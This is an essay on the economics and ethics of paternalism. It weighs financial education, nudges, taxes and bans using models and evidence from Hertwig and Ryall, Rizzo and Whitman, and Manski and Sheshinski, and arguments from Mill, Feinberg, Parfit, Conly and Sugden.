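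The law professor Lauren Willis argues in *Against Financial-Literacy Education* (2008) that financial education is a poor use of money. Most people know far less than they would need to compare modern mortgages, insurance policies and investments. Teaching them enough would take a lot of time, and they would have to keep learning as products changed. Financial firms can also spend much more on selling than schools can spend on teaching. Some courses may do harm by making people more confident without making them more competent. Willis thinks it makes no more sense to turn everyone into a financial expert than to expect people to act as their own doctors or lawyers.

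Supporters reply that the evidence has improved since 2008. A VoxEU column based on the 76 randomised trials, covering 33 countries, calls doubts about financial education's effectiveness "misguided". The courses also appear cheap. In the minority of trials that reported costs, Kaiser and colleagues found an average of about $60 per participant and a median of about $23.

These figures only partly address Willis's argument. We can't tell whether a course that costs $60 and improves behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations is worth taking, because the benefit isn't measured in dollars. The cost figures also usually leave out students' time. In Fernandes and colleagues' analysis, the courses whose length was reported lasted nearly ten hours on average. If an hour is worth $20 to a student, ten hours cost $200, more than three times the $60 cost of running the course.

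Suppose a course of this kind costs $260 in all and reduces mistakes as much as the practice lesson on compound interest did. That lesson reduced the most a person could lose by about 7 cents for every dollar of future payment. Even if people always suffered the largest possible loss, someone would need at least about $3,700 of such payments to recover the cost of the course. A person choosing how to invest a pension could easily recover it if the lesson lasted, but someone with a few hundred dollars in savings could not.

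This fits a theoretical argument by Annamaria Lusardi and two colleagues, which Gemmo and colleagues summarise. On this argument, well-paid people gain more from learning about finance because state benefits replace a smaller share of their earnings, so they have to save more for retirement. Poorer people may therefore be choosing sensibly when they learn less. Fernandes and colleagues also found weaker effects of education on people with low incomes. A planner who values a dollar more when it goes to a poor person has a reason to accept a lower return on teaching poor people, but giving them the money might do more good.

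Shorter, better-timed courses would need smaller benefits to be worthwhile. If one hour just before a decision does as much as 12 hours ten months earlier, the later lesson saves 11 hours, or $220 worth of a student's time. Timing lessons this way works best for decisions with a clear date, such as taking out a mortgage or joining a pension plan. It doesn't help with a habit such as buying a weekly lottery ticket, which has no obvious moment for a lesson.

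Willis's point about changing products is stronger for some subjects than for others. Someone who learned about mortgages ten years ago may not understand the ones on sale today. But as Lorenz and colleagues note, a 1926 personal finance guide already covered saving, compound interest and the risks of investing. Probability changes even less. A course in these basics doesn't go out of date, although students may forget what they learned.

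Relying on experts has problems too. Gemmo and colleagues describe a study in which a German brokerage offered selected customers free and unbiased investment advice. The customers who most needed it were the least likely to accept, and those who accepted rarely followed it. In an American experiment by Angela Hung and Joanne Yoong, by contrast, people who knew less about finance were more likely to ask for advice, and advice changed what people did only if they had asked for it. People who would refuse a lesson may still want to be told which fund to buy. Advice could replace ten hours of teaching for them, but they would still need a way to tell an honest adviser from a salesman.

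## Can the planner be trusted to choose the right instrument?

A government that offers people lessons, nudges or advice may, like a salesman, have interests of its own. The planner described so far wants only what is best for people and knows enough to work out what that is. Real policymakers listen to lobbyists, make mistakes, and know little about most of the people they hope to help, and any of these could lead them to pick the wrong instrument.

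### A policymaker who would rather not teach

Hertwig and Ryall (2019), in *Nudge Versus Boost*, ask whether a policymaker would remove a person's bias if doing so were free. In their model, the person repeatedly faces the same kind of decision. Each time, the policymaker can do nothing, nudge him, or give him a free boost that permanently removes his bias. After a boost, his beliefs are correct and nudges no longer work on him.

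In one example, a man eats at two cafeterias, one laid out to promote healthy food and one not. He gets little exercise, so a light meal is best for him 80 percent of the time. He picks the cafeteria that suits his needs 60 percent of the time but thinks he does so 90 percent of the time, so he eats a light meal in the healthy cafeteria and a large one in the ordinary cafeteria. The table shows how often each case arises.

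| | He needs a light meal | He needs a large meal |
|---|---|---|
| He is in the healthy cafeteria | 48% | 8% |
| He is in the ordinary cafeteria | 32% | 12% |

His meal is right in 48 + 12 = 60 percent of cases, but it would be right in 80 percent if he always ate a light meal. A policymaker can achieve this with a nudge, by laying out the ordinary cafeteria like the healthy one, or with a boost, by teaching him how poor his knack is. If she only wants what is best for him, the two do equally well.

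Now suppose the man really does pick the right cafeteria 90 percent of the time, so following the layout gives him the right meal 90 percent of the time. Only the light meals contain spinach, so spinach growers lobby the policymaker to promote them. She lays out both cafeterias to promote light meals, and the man's success rate falls to 80 percent. An observer who counted light meals would see them rise to 100 percent in both examples, from 56 percent in the first and 74 percent in the second, even though the nudge helps the man in the first and harms him in the second.

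The policymaker's choice between nudging and teaching depends on what she expects to want later. Suppose she gains a point whenever the man does what she wants and loses a point whenever he doesn't. Without her intervention, his bias leads him to do the opposite of what she wants. She wants what is best for him on nine days out of ten, and something else on the tenth. If she nudges him and nudges always work, she gains a point every day. If she teaches him, he does what is best for himself, so she gains a point on nine days and loses one on the tenth, for an average of 0.8 points a day.

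She will therefore never teach him, even on a day when they want the same thing and teaching is free, because nudging works just as well that day and leaves her able to steer him when they disagree. This holds even if they disagree on only one day in a thousand, and however patient she is. Hertwig and Ryall prove it for any policymaker whose aims conflict with the person's in some situations but not others, as long as nudges work in both kinds of situation.

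The answer can change if nudges don't work on days when the two agree. Teaching is then the only way to get what they both want today. Suppose they disagree on eight days out of ten, and the policymaker values a point tomorrow at δ points today. By teaching him on a day of agreement, she gains a point instead of losing one, a benefit of 2. On later days she will average −0.6 points instead of +0.6, a cost of 1.2 a day. She teaches him if

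2 ≥ 1.2δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at most 0.625. An impatient policymaker teaches, and a patient one keeps her power to nudge. If they disagreed on fewer than half of all days, she would teach him however patient she was.

More generally, let p be the share of situations in which they disagree, and let a and c be how much she expects to gain from getting her way when they agree and when they disagree. She teaches if

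δ ≤ a/(p(a + c))

Hertwig and Ryall give a stricter condition, δ ≤ a(1 − p)/(cp), which would put the limit at 0.25 in this example. Their derivation multiplies today's gain by the chance of a day of agreement, even though today is already known to be one. This error makes teaching look rarer in their model than it should be, but it doesn't affect the result for nudges that always work.

It also makes no difference to their medical example. An elderly man has symptoms that indicate cancer in 5 percent of cases and colitis, a less serious disease, in the rest. He wants conventional treatment only if he has cancer. He tests positive for cancer on a test that is right 90 percent of the time. The true chance that he has it is 32 percent, but he thinks it is 90 percent because he ignores how rare the cancer is. The policymaker has the opposite preference. She favours drugs for colitis, because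 they often work, and opposes expensive cancer treatment that would hardly lengthen an old man's life.

If nudges always work, nudging the man gives him treatment that suits his own wishes only 10 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if she leaves him alone and 95 percent if she teaches him to interpret the test. If fear makes him impossible to nudge after a positive test, she would teach him only if δ were below about 0.11, or 0.02 by the printed condition. Hertwig and Ryall assume that δ is at least 0.5, so she never teaches him. She may sincerely believe that the drugs would be good for him, so she need not be corrupt. The example counts every wrong treatment as equally bad, which few patients would accept when one of the errors is an untreated cancer.

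The threat of losing office improves the policymaker's choice only a little. In a three-period version of the model, she wins a bonus, such as re-election, if the person has had at least as many good results as bad ones, or if she has taught him in time. She always starts by nudging. If bad results then put the bonus at risk, and it is large enough, she switches to teaching. If he has been lucky despite her nudges, she keeps nudging.

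These results are more striking because the model assumes teaching is free, but they don't depend on that assumption, since a costly boost would appeal to the policymaker even less. They do depend on the assumption that teaching people removes the policymaker's power to nudge them. But the man in the spinach example had no bias, and the layout still influenced his choice. Someone who understands statistics may also accept a pension default to save trouble. Real lessons leave much of the error in place, as in the compound-interest experiments, so a policymaker would give up less by offering one. The model also assumes that nobody else can teach the person, and it leaves out taxes, which work on educated people too. Its most useful lesson may be that the office that runs the nudges shouldn't also decide what schools teach about them.

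Policymakers can also do harm because they are biased themselves. A policymaker who shares a person's bias sees nothing to correct. Hertwig and Ryall show that for every harmful nudge a self-interested policymaker would choose, some bias would lead a well-meaning one to choose it too. *Expert Paternalism*, a law review article, argues that experts still make better decisions than laypeople, even when they have similar biases. This is a good answer for technical questions, such as how to read a test result, but expertise doesn't resolve disagreements about what a patient should want.

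### What a planner would have to know

A planner with good intentions and no biases may still know too little. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well, because much of the knowledge they needed was scattered among people who each knew only their own circumstances. *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2009) applies his argument to planners who want to correct people's mistakes. *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking*, a chapter of *Escaping Paternalism* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2019), lists seven things such a planner must know. The first is what people truly prefer. The others concern the size of people's biases, how biases interact and vary from person to person, what people already do about them, and how people respond to being corrected.

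It is hard for outsiders to see how people manage their own biases. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, give the example of a dieter who allows herself dessert at weekends. She may seem to be breaking her diet when she is following it. Other people avoid shops that tempt them, or talk over big decisions with their families. A planner who measures bias in a laboratory, where people can't use these strategies, may set a tax to correct a problem that people have already partly solved in everyday life.

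Rizzo and Whitman also worry that people will stop controlling themselves if the government does it for them, and that their self-control will weaken with disuse. They cite a study in which two weeks of practice improved people's self-control in an unrelated task. This is weak evidence, because large replications of related research on willpower have found little or no effect.

Biases can also offset each other. Suppose a man is considering an exercise programme that takes 5 units of effort now and brings benefits worth 8 later. His present bias makes him multiply future benefits by β = 0.6, but he is also too optimistic and expects benefits worth 10. He values them at 0.6 × 10 = 6 and starts the programme, which is the right decision. If a teacher corrects his optimism, he values the benefits at 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and stays at home, so an accurate lesson leaves him worse off. Educators who want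 people to judge risks correctly therefore need to know what other mistakes those people make.

People can have opposite biases. In a study by Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman that Rizzo and Whitman cite, 29 percent of people gave extra weight to the present when choosing between sums of money, while 37 percent gave extra weight to the future. Choices about money are a poor test of present bias, but both biases also appeared in choices about healthy food, where 15 percent favored the present and 7 percent the future. Biases varied more within demographic groups than between them, so a planner can't solve the problem by setting separate policies for groups such as graduates and non-graduates.

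Finally, people may make up for a correction elsewhere. Rizzo and Whitman suggest that people who cut down on sugary drinks may eat more of something else. But in a Dutch trial with 641 children, published in 2012, those who drank a sugar-free drink every day for 18 months gained about a kilogram less than those who drank a sugary one. Rizzo and Whitman therefore go too far when they say there is no reliable evidence that people lose weight when they cut down on sugary drinks.

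### How good does an estimate have to be?

The usual reply to Rizzo and Whitman is that a rough estimate can be better than doing nothing. An essay published by the Cato Institute (2021) argues that Hayek's general doubts about planners can't settle concrete questions, such as whether to tax sugary drinks. The planner has to look at the evidence on each product. Setting no tax also relies on a guess, since it is the best policy only if the average internality is zero.

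The formula for the best single tax shows how much error a planner can afford. The average loss is proportional to (b̄ − t)² + Var(b) with a tax of t and to b̄² + Var(b) without one, where b̄ is the average bias. The tax therefore reduces the loss whenever

0 < t < 2b̄

A $1 tax therefore does some good if the average bias is above 50 cents. The planner doesn't need to know how widely people's biases vary. A planner who is unsure can also choose a tax near the low end of the plausible range.

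This answers much of the objection for goods such as cigarettes, where most evidence suggests people overlook some harm. It doesn't help when the sign of the average bias is in doubt. If as many people worry too much about the future as too little, the average may be close to zero or negative, and a tax meant to correct present bias would do harm. The condition also leaves out the cost of running the tax, and it adds up gains and losses in dollars, so it allows some people to lose. It also helps less with nudges and courses, because their effects are so uneven.

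Rizzo and Whitman give a fuel-economy mandate as an example of a policy that requires too much knowledge. Cass Sunstein defends such a mandate by arguing that car buyers may overlook fuel costs. Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel gave car shoppers clear information about fuel savings, expressed in terms such as trips to Hawaii, and found no significant effect on the cars they bought. The shoppers may have cared more about legroom and acceleration, or they may have forgotten or distrusted the information. A mandate needs stronger evidence than a small tax does because it takes the less efficient cars away from everyone, including people with good reasons for wanting one.

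### When does a mandate beat free choice?

In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2023, revised January 2026), Manski and Sheshinski work out what that evidence would have to show. They assume that everyone has stable preferences but may fail to choose the best option. The harm from free choice then depends on how often people pick each wrong option, multiplied by how much worse that option is for them. Psychologists have measured the frequency of these mistakes much more often than their severity.

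If people's choices have nothing to do with what suits them, the best mandate is always at least as good as free choice. Suppose treatment A works only for 60 percent of patients and treatment B only for the other 40 percent. A mandate for A cures 60 percent, while patients who choose by tossing a coin cure only half of themselves. But if a share α of patients choose correctly and the rest toss a coin, free choice cures

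α + 0.5(1 − α)

of them, which is more than 60 percent as soon as α is above 0.2. If A were right for 90 percent of patients, free choice would win only if α were above 0.8. The more alike people are, the better they have to choose for freedom to beat a mandate.

A planner usually knows much less than this. Suppose trials show that A works for 60 percent of patients and B for 50 percent, but nobody knows how many patients would respond to both, or how well patients choose. The two figures add up to 110 percent, so at least 10 percent of patients must respond to both treatments and would be cured whichever they chose. Everyone else might choose correctly or incorrectly. Free choice could therefore cure anywhere between 10 and 100 percent of patients, and the planner can't tell whether it would cure more than the 60 percent cured by mandating A.

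Manski and Sheshinski recommend that planners admit this uncertainty and use a rule designed for it. Under one such rule, minimax regret, the planner chooses the policy whose largest possible shortfall from the best available policy is smallest. Mandating A could fall short by up to 40 percentage points, if free choice would have cured everyone. Free choice could fall short by up to 50 points, if it cured 10 percent when a mandate would have cured 60. A planner following this rule would therefore mandate A.

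But free choice does so badly here only if patients systematically pick the worse treatment. If their errors are random, so that each patient is at least as likely to pick the better treatment as the worse one, free choice cures at least 55 percent, the average of the two treatments. It can then fall short by at most 5 points, and the rule favours free choice. This one modest assumption reverses the answer, but people who want to correct internalities reject it because present bias pushes people's errors in one direction.

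Medical guidelines raise the same question. An American guideline recommends routine screening for women whose chance of developing breast cancer in the next five years is below 1.7 percent, and closer monitoring or other measures for those above it. The tool that calculates this risk ignores some things a doctor may know, such as how old a woman's relatives were when they became ill. But much psychological research has found that statistical formulas predict better than doctors, even when the doctors have extra information. Manski and Sheshinski reply that this research mostly tested yes-or-no predictions and didn't consider what patients wanted, so it can't show that doctors should always follow the guideline.

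They also point out that a mistaken probability does harm only if it changes the decision. A doctor who thinks a woman's risk is 20 percent when it is 3 percent still correctly recommends closer monitoring. If he thinks it is 1.8 percent when it is 1.6 percent, his small error leads to the wrong recommendation, though little is at stake so close to the threshold for monitoring. A course that lowered the first estimate from 20 percent to 4 percent would improve the doctor's score on any test without changing his recommendation. Similarly, a planner can't judge the value of statistical education by how far it straightens the probability weighting curve without knowing which decisions people face.

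### Planners who project their own ideals

When planners don't know what people want, they may rely on their own preferences. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested this by asking volunteers to decide which payments other people could choose from, some smaller and earlier, others larger and later. The volunteers often removed the smaller, earlier payments because they believed that doing so helped the choosers, though they could have given advice instead.

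They removed impatient options even when all the payments lay in the future. Present bias can't justify this, because it affects choices only when a payment is immediate.

*Projective Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2019), an earlier version of the study, sets out three possible motives. A volunteer might act like a well-informed social planner. She might remove options she wishes she could resist herself, as a man who can't stop eating biscuits might keep them away from his guests. Or she might push other people towards her own ideals, as a keen saver might make everyone save. The third motive explained the volunteers' behaviour best, and their choices in the laboratory predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported.

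Better information may only partly solve the problem. In *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), some volunteers learned what another person preferred before imposing an option on them. The volunteers relied on their own preferences about as much as on this information. They were also more likely to impose an option if it carried no risk, even after accounting for their own preferences. If officials behave the same way, they may be too quick to treat other people's gambles as mistakes.

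Unlike these volunteers, officials have to justify their decisions and may have better evidence. But voters choose governments, and the link with support for real policies suggests that some demand for correcting internalities comes from people who want others to live the way they themselves think best.

### Do nudges weaken support for taxes?

A policymaker may also choose the wrong instrument because it is easier to win support for. Nudges and taxes can work together, but if voters think a nudge has solved a problem, they may see no need for a tax. In 2017 Richard Thaler pointed out that people who raised this worry had cited no evidence beyond a newspaper article. George Loewenstein, who had helped to design the money machine, co-wrote that article. Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho explain in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that Thaler's remark prompted them to run experiments.

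The researchers asked people to imagine they were policymakers. The nudge would enrol households with a green energy supplier unless they opted out, and the tax was $40 per ton of carbon. In some experiments, one group could adopt only the tax, while another could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In others, everyone considered both policies, but some decided on the nudge first. The researchers also tested two retirement policies, a pension default and higher Social Security contributions in return for higher benefits. The table shows support for the tax or the higher contributions in several tests.

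| Participants and policies | Without the nudge, or before it | With the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Online volunteers, carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| Online volunteers, carbon tax with its costs spelled out | 45% | 26% |
| The same tax, with a pension nudge instead of a green one | 44% | 44% |
| Graduates of a public policy school, carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| Graduates of a public policy school, Social Security | 64% | 54% |

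A nudge reduced support for the tax only when both addressed the same problem, which suggests that people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once (third row). People who considered the tax first supported the nudge about as much as everyone else did. The graduates' result for Social Security narrowly missed statistical significance, as did some of the other comparisons, but the overall pattern is consistent.

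The participants also tended to think the nudge would be at least as effective as the tax. In the last experiment, 70 percent supported the tax when they considered it first, and 60 percent did when they considered the nudge first. When the researchers told people that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, support for the tax was 72 percent even though the nudge came first. Support for the nudge hardly changed.

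In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), Nick Chater and Loewenstein extend the argument from voters to companies and researchers. They argue that industries promote solutions aimed at individuals, such as recycling and tracking one's carbon footprint, partly to avoid taxes and regulation. They also argue that behavioural economists, including themselves, have unintentionally helped industries do this. Later experiments by Hagmann, Chater, Loewenstein and a colleague found that people who had read about policies aimed at individuals were more likely to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem.

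Defenders of nudges reply that answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of how governments legislate. Britain set up the first government nudge unit in 2010 and still began taxing sugary drinks in 2018. Where voters would reject a tax anyway, the alternative to a nudge may be no policy. These are fair points, and the experiments don't show that any government has dropped a tax because it had a nudge. But the possible loss is large where a tax would do much more good than a nudge, as it would for household electricity. Governments can easily reduce this danger by publishing an honest estimate of a nudge's effect when they introduce it.

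## May a planner override choices that harm only the chooser?

A government may have no right to correct a mistake that harms only the person making it, even if it has good evidence of the mistake, knows how to correct it, and reports the effects of its policies honestly. *The Behavioral Welfare Paradox* (Just, 2017) argues that economists can't settle this question by adding up gains and losses, because evidence that people choose badly also undermines the usual way of checking whether a policy has helped them. It concludes that such policies rest on moral arguments, and that policymakers should recognise this. One of its examples is seat belt laws, which aimed mainly to save drivers from their own poor decisions. New York became the first American state to require drivers to wear a seat belt in 1984, and by 1995 only New Hampshire had no such law.

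### Mill and the harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against using law to override choices that harm only the chooser. His rule, now known as the harm principle, allows society to use force or penalties against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. Mill wrote that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Others may warn him, argue with him or beg him to stop, but they may not compel him.

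Mill thought that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than any official does. A majority that interferes in private life tends to go by its own tastes, so it will probably interfere in the wrong place. People also need to make their own choices to develop judgement and self-control, which grow stronger with use. Society has all of childhood to teach people to think ahead, so it can't claim to need the power to command them as adults.

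Mill applied the rule to several of the planner's instruments in the last chapter of *On Liberty*. He thought the law could require a warning label on poison, because no buyer could want not to know that it is poisonous. But he considered a tax meant only to make alcohol harder to get a milder form of prohibition, justified only if prohibition would be. He accepted that governments have to raise money, and thought they should first tax the goods people can best spare, especially those that are harmful in excess. His rule therefore forbids a cigarette tax whose only purpose is to correct smokers' mistakes, but allows the same tax if the government needs the money.

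Mill also allowed one kind of force. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge might hold, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. A lottery player who knows her odds is also taking a risk she understands, so Mill would leave her alone. He was less sure about people who make a living from others' gambling, and declined to say whether the law should close their gambling houses.

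Much of this case depends on what usually works. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, points out that such an argument supports only a presumption against interfering, which evidence could overturn in a particular case. He finds a second argument in Mill, based on the value of free choice itself, but thinks even this allows some paternalism. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, for example, because they would lose the freedom his rule is meant to protect.

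### Is the choice really the person's own?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg turned Mill's remarks about the bridge into a general theory in *Harm to Self* (1986), which Arneson explains and criticises in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005). A soft paternalist protects people only from choices that are not voluntary enough, while a hard paternalist will sometimes override fully voluntary ones. Threats, factual mistakes, bad reasoning, strong emotion and haste all make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary when the stakes are higher, so one that is voluntary enough for buying the wrong aspirin may not be voluntary enough for an irreversible operation.

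This theory supports helping Anna, who never thinks about what smoking does to her health, at least until she is aware of the harm. It gives no reason to stop Ben, who has considered the harm and still wants to smoke. But Feinberg was stricter about criminal law than about taxes, and accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking.

Philosophers also distinguish weak from strong paternalists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, a weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose to achieve their ends, for example by making people wear seat belts if they care more about safety than convenience. A strong paternalist also interferes with the ends themselves, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he prefers the wind in his hair to safety.

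Planners who correct internalities usually claim to be weak paternalists, but present bias makes weak paternalism hard to distinguish from strong paternalism. Arneson imagines young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers, who care more about health and less about style, tend to regret it. On Feinberg's theory, the young have authority over their own futures, so a soft paternalist must let them smoke.

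Arneson thinks that Feinberg asks too much of the idea of a voluntary choice. People can ruin their lives through careful, well-informed decisions and, with luck, do well on impulse. He would favour a law that makes walkers wear red in the woods during the hunting season, even if every walker knew the danger and carried insurance, and no hunter would feel guilty about an accident. He also argues from fairness that a ban on foolish options takes little from people who choose well and helps people who choose badly, who tend to be worse off to begin with. A planner who gives priority to the worst off therefore has a reason to restrict choice. This argument does not support every policy, however, since a tax can take money from poor people who go on making the same mistake.

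### Is your future self another person?

The word "internality" suggests a way to justify intervention under Mill's harm principle. If a smoker of 20 and the man he becomes at 60 are different enough to count as two people, the smoker is harming someone else, and the government may stop him.

The philosopher Derek Parfit provided the theory behind this argument. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) says that most of us believe any future person must either be us or be someone else. Parfit came to argue that what matters in survival is a set of psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which come in degrees and weaken over the years. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a boy who starts smoking knowing that he may suffer greatly for it 50 years later. The boy cares no more about that future sufferer than he might about a stranger. The London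 Review of Books' review of *Reasons and Persons* explains that, on Parfit's view, the boy's imprudence is immoral rather than irrational. Parfit thought that this strengthened the case for stopping him.

One objection is that people constantly make decisions for their later selves, as a woman of 20 does when she marries, trains as a doctor or takes out a mortgage. If her later self were a third party, she would need the consent of someone who doesn't exist yet. A defender of Parfit could reply that parents also decide for children who can't consent, and that we stop them only when they do serious harm. That reply is reasonable, but it limits the argument to choices that seriously harm the later self.

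Even then, the argument fits internalities poorly. Present bias mostly concerns the difference between now and soon. Someone who puts off an unpleasant job from April 1 to April 15 leaves it to a self who is two weeks older and has nearly all the same memories and plans. Likewise, a lottery player who buys a ticket on Monday is nearly the same person when she loses her $5 on Saturday.

The argument also counts against choices that involve no internality. Suppose a woman has no present bias but cares 5 percent less about each year than about the year before. She gives her welfare in 40 years a weight of 0.95 to the power 40, or about 13 percent. Economists who correct only present bias would leave her alone. If the older woman were another person, a planner could hardly accept giving her welfare an eighth of the weight of the younger woman's. But if they were two people, making the younger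 woman save would mean taking money from one person to give it to another, who might well be richer. Parfit's view therefore supports action against grave and distant harms, such as those of smoking, but it doesn't make internalities in general a harm to others.

### Somebody has to arrange the cafeteria

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known defence of nudges is that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some dish at the front, and a pension scheme has to either enrol employees who never return the form or leave them out. Every website has a design, as Sunstein says in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*. If a customer will take whichever food is at the front, the manager might as well put the better one there.

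Critics accept that the manager will influence Joe but deny that this entitles her to steer him. A teacher can't help showing what she thinks of a pupil's politics, but she would be wrong to practise facial expressions to change his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether Joe chooses more autonomously if the food ends up in the same place by chance than if the manager puts it there deliberately. He eats the same lunch either way, but only in the second case has the manager acted on a view about what he ought to eat.

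The best reply is that a manager who knows how the layout affects people can't avoid responsibility by choosing at random. If she tosses a coin, knowing that heads will lead 30 more customers to eat a cake they will regret, she has chosen to run that risk. But she often has other options, such as putting the cake and the fruit side by side. Similarly, an employer can ask new staff to tick "yes" or "no" to a pension. Patients agree to surgery more readily when they hear that 90 percent survive than when they hear that 10 percent die, and a surgeon who knows this can tell them both. And nobody has to print a graphic warning, or pass a law telling private employers which default to use. The argument therefore supports designing public forms and canteens with care, but it doesn't justify most of what a planner might want to do.

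Thaler and Sunstein's second safeguard is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This is an internal standard in the sense of Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism*, meaning that it belongs to the person's own point of view, which Ben-Moshe takes to include her ideal self. The standard works well for someone who has already said what she wants, such as a driver who types a destination into a GPS or a smoker who has asked for help quitting.

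The test of whether people approve of a nudge afterwards works less well when the nudge shapes their judgement. An employee whose firm enrols her in a pension may be glad of the money at 65, but if the firm had left her out, she might have been equally glad to have more to spend at 35. Sunstein acknowledged in a 2018 comment on the test that it gives no single answer in such cases. It also gives no answer for Joe if, as critics of the "inner rational agent" suspect, he has no settled preference between cake and fruit. Approval afterwards isn't always necessary, either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* points out that a man pulled off an unsafe bridge may complain, but that his complaint doesn't make the rescue wrong.

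### Conly's case for bans

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks nudges are too weak. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that we value free choice largely because it helps us reach our goals, so when people regularly choose in ways that defeat their own goals, a government that stops them is helping them get what they want. She would ban the sale of cigarettes. She accepts a ban only if it serves people's own long-term ends, works, does more good than harm, and is the most efficient way to achieve its goal.

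Anna and Ben show how her test works. For each pack they don't buy, a ban would leave Anna $2 better off and Ben $1 worse off. If every smoker were like Anna or Ben, a ban would do more good than harm as long as more than a third of them were like Anna.

But some people want cigarettes much more than Ben does. Suppose Clara would pay $25 for a pack, knowing that it costs her $8 in money and $5 in health. A ban costs her $12 a pack, as much as six people like Anna would gain from it. A $5 tax would stop Anna as effectively as a ban while letting Clara go on smoking, and the government could give the $5 back. Conly's requirement of efficiency will therefore often favour a tax over a ban. Her case for bans is stronger for products that hardly anyone has a good reason to want. Few diners care which fat is in their pastry, and Sunstein accepts that very strong evidence might justify banning trans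 fats.

Conly's critics also deny that freedom is valuable only as a means. Mill thought it mattered what kind of people we become by choosing, and Kantians object that coercion fails to respect people as rational agents. If being in charge of one's own life is part of a good life, a ban causes a loss that Clara's $12 doesn't include. The size of this loss depends on the ban. As Arneson says, a seat belt rule barely reduces a person's control over his life, while a religious government that prescribes how he must live takes away nearly all of it.

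### Sugden's case for opportunity

Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner rational agent, would give up the social planner altogether. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that economists should address citizens and recommend arrangements that each of them could accept as in their own interest. He judges arrangements by the opportunity they give people, who are better off when they can get more of the things they might want, whether or not their wants are consistent. Joe benefits from a cafeteria that sells both cake and fruit, and nobody has to decide which he really prefers. Sugden also shows that competitive markets do well by this standard even if people's preferences are unstable, because firms profit by offering whatever people are willing to pay for at the time.

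Under the simplest form of the standard, one set of options is better than another if it contains everything in the other and something more. A ban on cigarettes makes smokers worse off because it only removes an option. But a default leaves Joe's options as they were, and a tax whose proceeds go back to smokers removes some combinations of goods while adding others. A free course adds a skill but uses public money. The simple standard doesn't settle whether any of these is an improvement, so an employer can't use it to choose a pension default.

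A more serious difficulty is that people sometimes want fewer options. Victorian gentlemen often agreed to duels only because they were afraid of looking like cowards. According to the Victorian Web, the legal ban on duelling gave them an honourable excuse to refuse. Some gamblers likewise ask casinos to turn them away. Sugden can answer that people may arrange such limits for themselves, but that this doesn't entitle anyone to impose them on people who haven't asked. This answer works for the gamblers but not for the duellists, who couldn't ask for protection without looking like cowards.

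Options that people misunderstand are worth less too. A shopper who believes that Bayer contains a better drug gains little from being able to pay triple for it. Sugden supports rules against confusing prices, so he agrees with the planner about some clear factual mistakes. They disagree about people like Norma, who understands both the salad and the pizza.

### Steering people and teaching them

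Some nudges work without people noticing. In an experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, office workers paid for their coffee more often when a picture of a pair of eyes hung above the machine. Most of those questioned either hadn't noticed the picture or saw no connection with paying. A cafeteria customer can at least see that the fruit is at the front, though not why. A smoker who reads a warning on a packet can tell that someone put it there and why.

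Sunstein answers that officials should never hide what they are doing. Openness is necessary but not enough, since a government could announce that it was going to put subliminal messages in television programmes. The encyclopedia suggests a better test, by which a nudge limits a person's autonomy if, on learning of its influence, she would reject it and it would stop working on her. Many defaults do well by this test. In a study of end-of-life care, a default had just as much effect when people knew that the researchers had chosen it to influence them.

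Officials therefore seem to lose little by being open about a nudge. But the default may have kept working because people who knew about it were still too passive to resist, and openness doesn't resolve the complaint that the nudge exploits this passivity. The default may even strengthen people's habit of accepting whatever option they are given, because the habit now brings good results. Warning labels and calorie counts avoid this problem because they give people a reason to weigh for themselves.

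Education looks even more respectful than a default, because it exercises the judgement that a default bypasses. It is also one of the few measures that Mill allowed without reservation. A teacher can explain a dispute without taking sides. She can tell a lottery player that a ticket wins one time in a hundred, and set out the arguments for and against expected utility. But if she marks the player down for giving that chance a weight of more than 1 percent, she takes Savage's side in his dispute with Allais.

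But education takes time, and a compulsory ten-hour course restricts people's freedom far more than a pension default they can reject in ten minutes. Sunstein adds that people also decide whether to make a choice themselves. Someone who finds pensions boring and would rather leave them to an expert has made such a decision, and forcing her to study them overrides it.

Education can also shift blame. Willis argues that when courses fail, the public blames people for their own money troubles because they have been taught, and loses interest in regulating the firms that sold them bad products. Mill, by contrast, wrote that if many adults can't take account of distant consequences, "society has itself to blame". On his view, a government that offers a course still has to check whether it works.

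### Large help at little cost

Colin Camerer and four colleagues, including Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, proposed a compromise in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). They recommend policies that greatly help people who make mistakes and cost other people little or nothing, and call this "asymmetric paternalism". Let p be the share of people who make the mistake, B the benefit to each of them, C the cost to each of the others, I the cost of running the policy per person, and ΔΠ the change in firms' profits per person. The policy does more good than harm if

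pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

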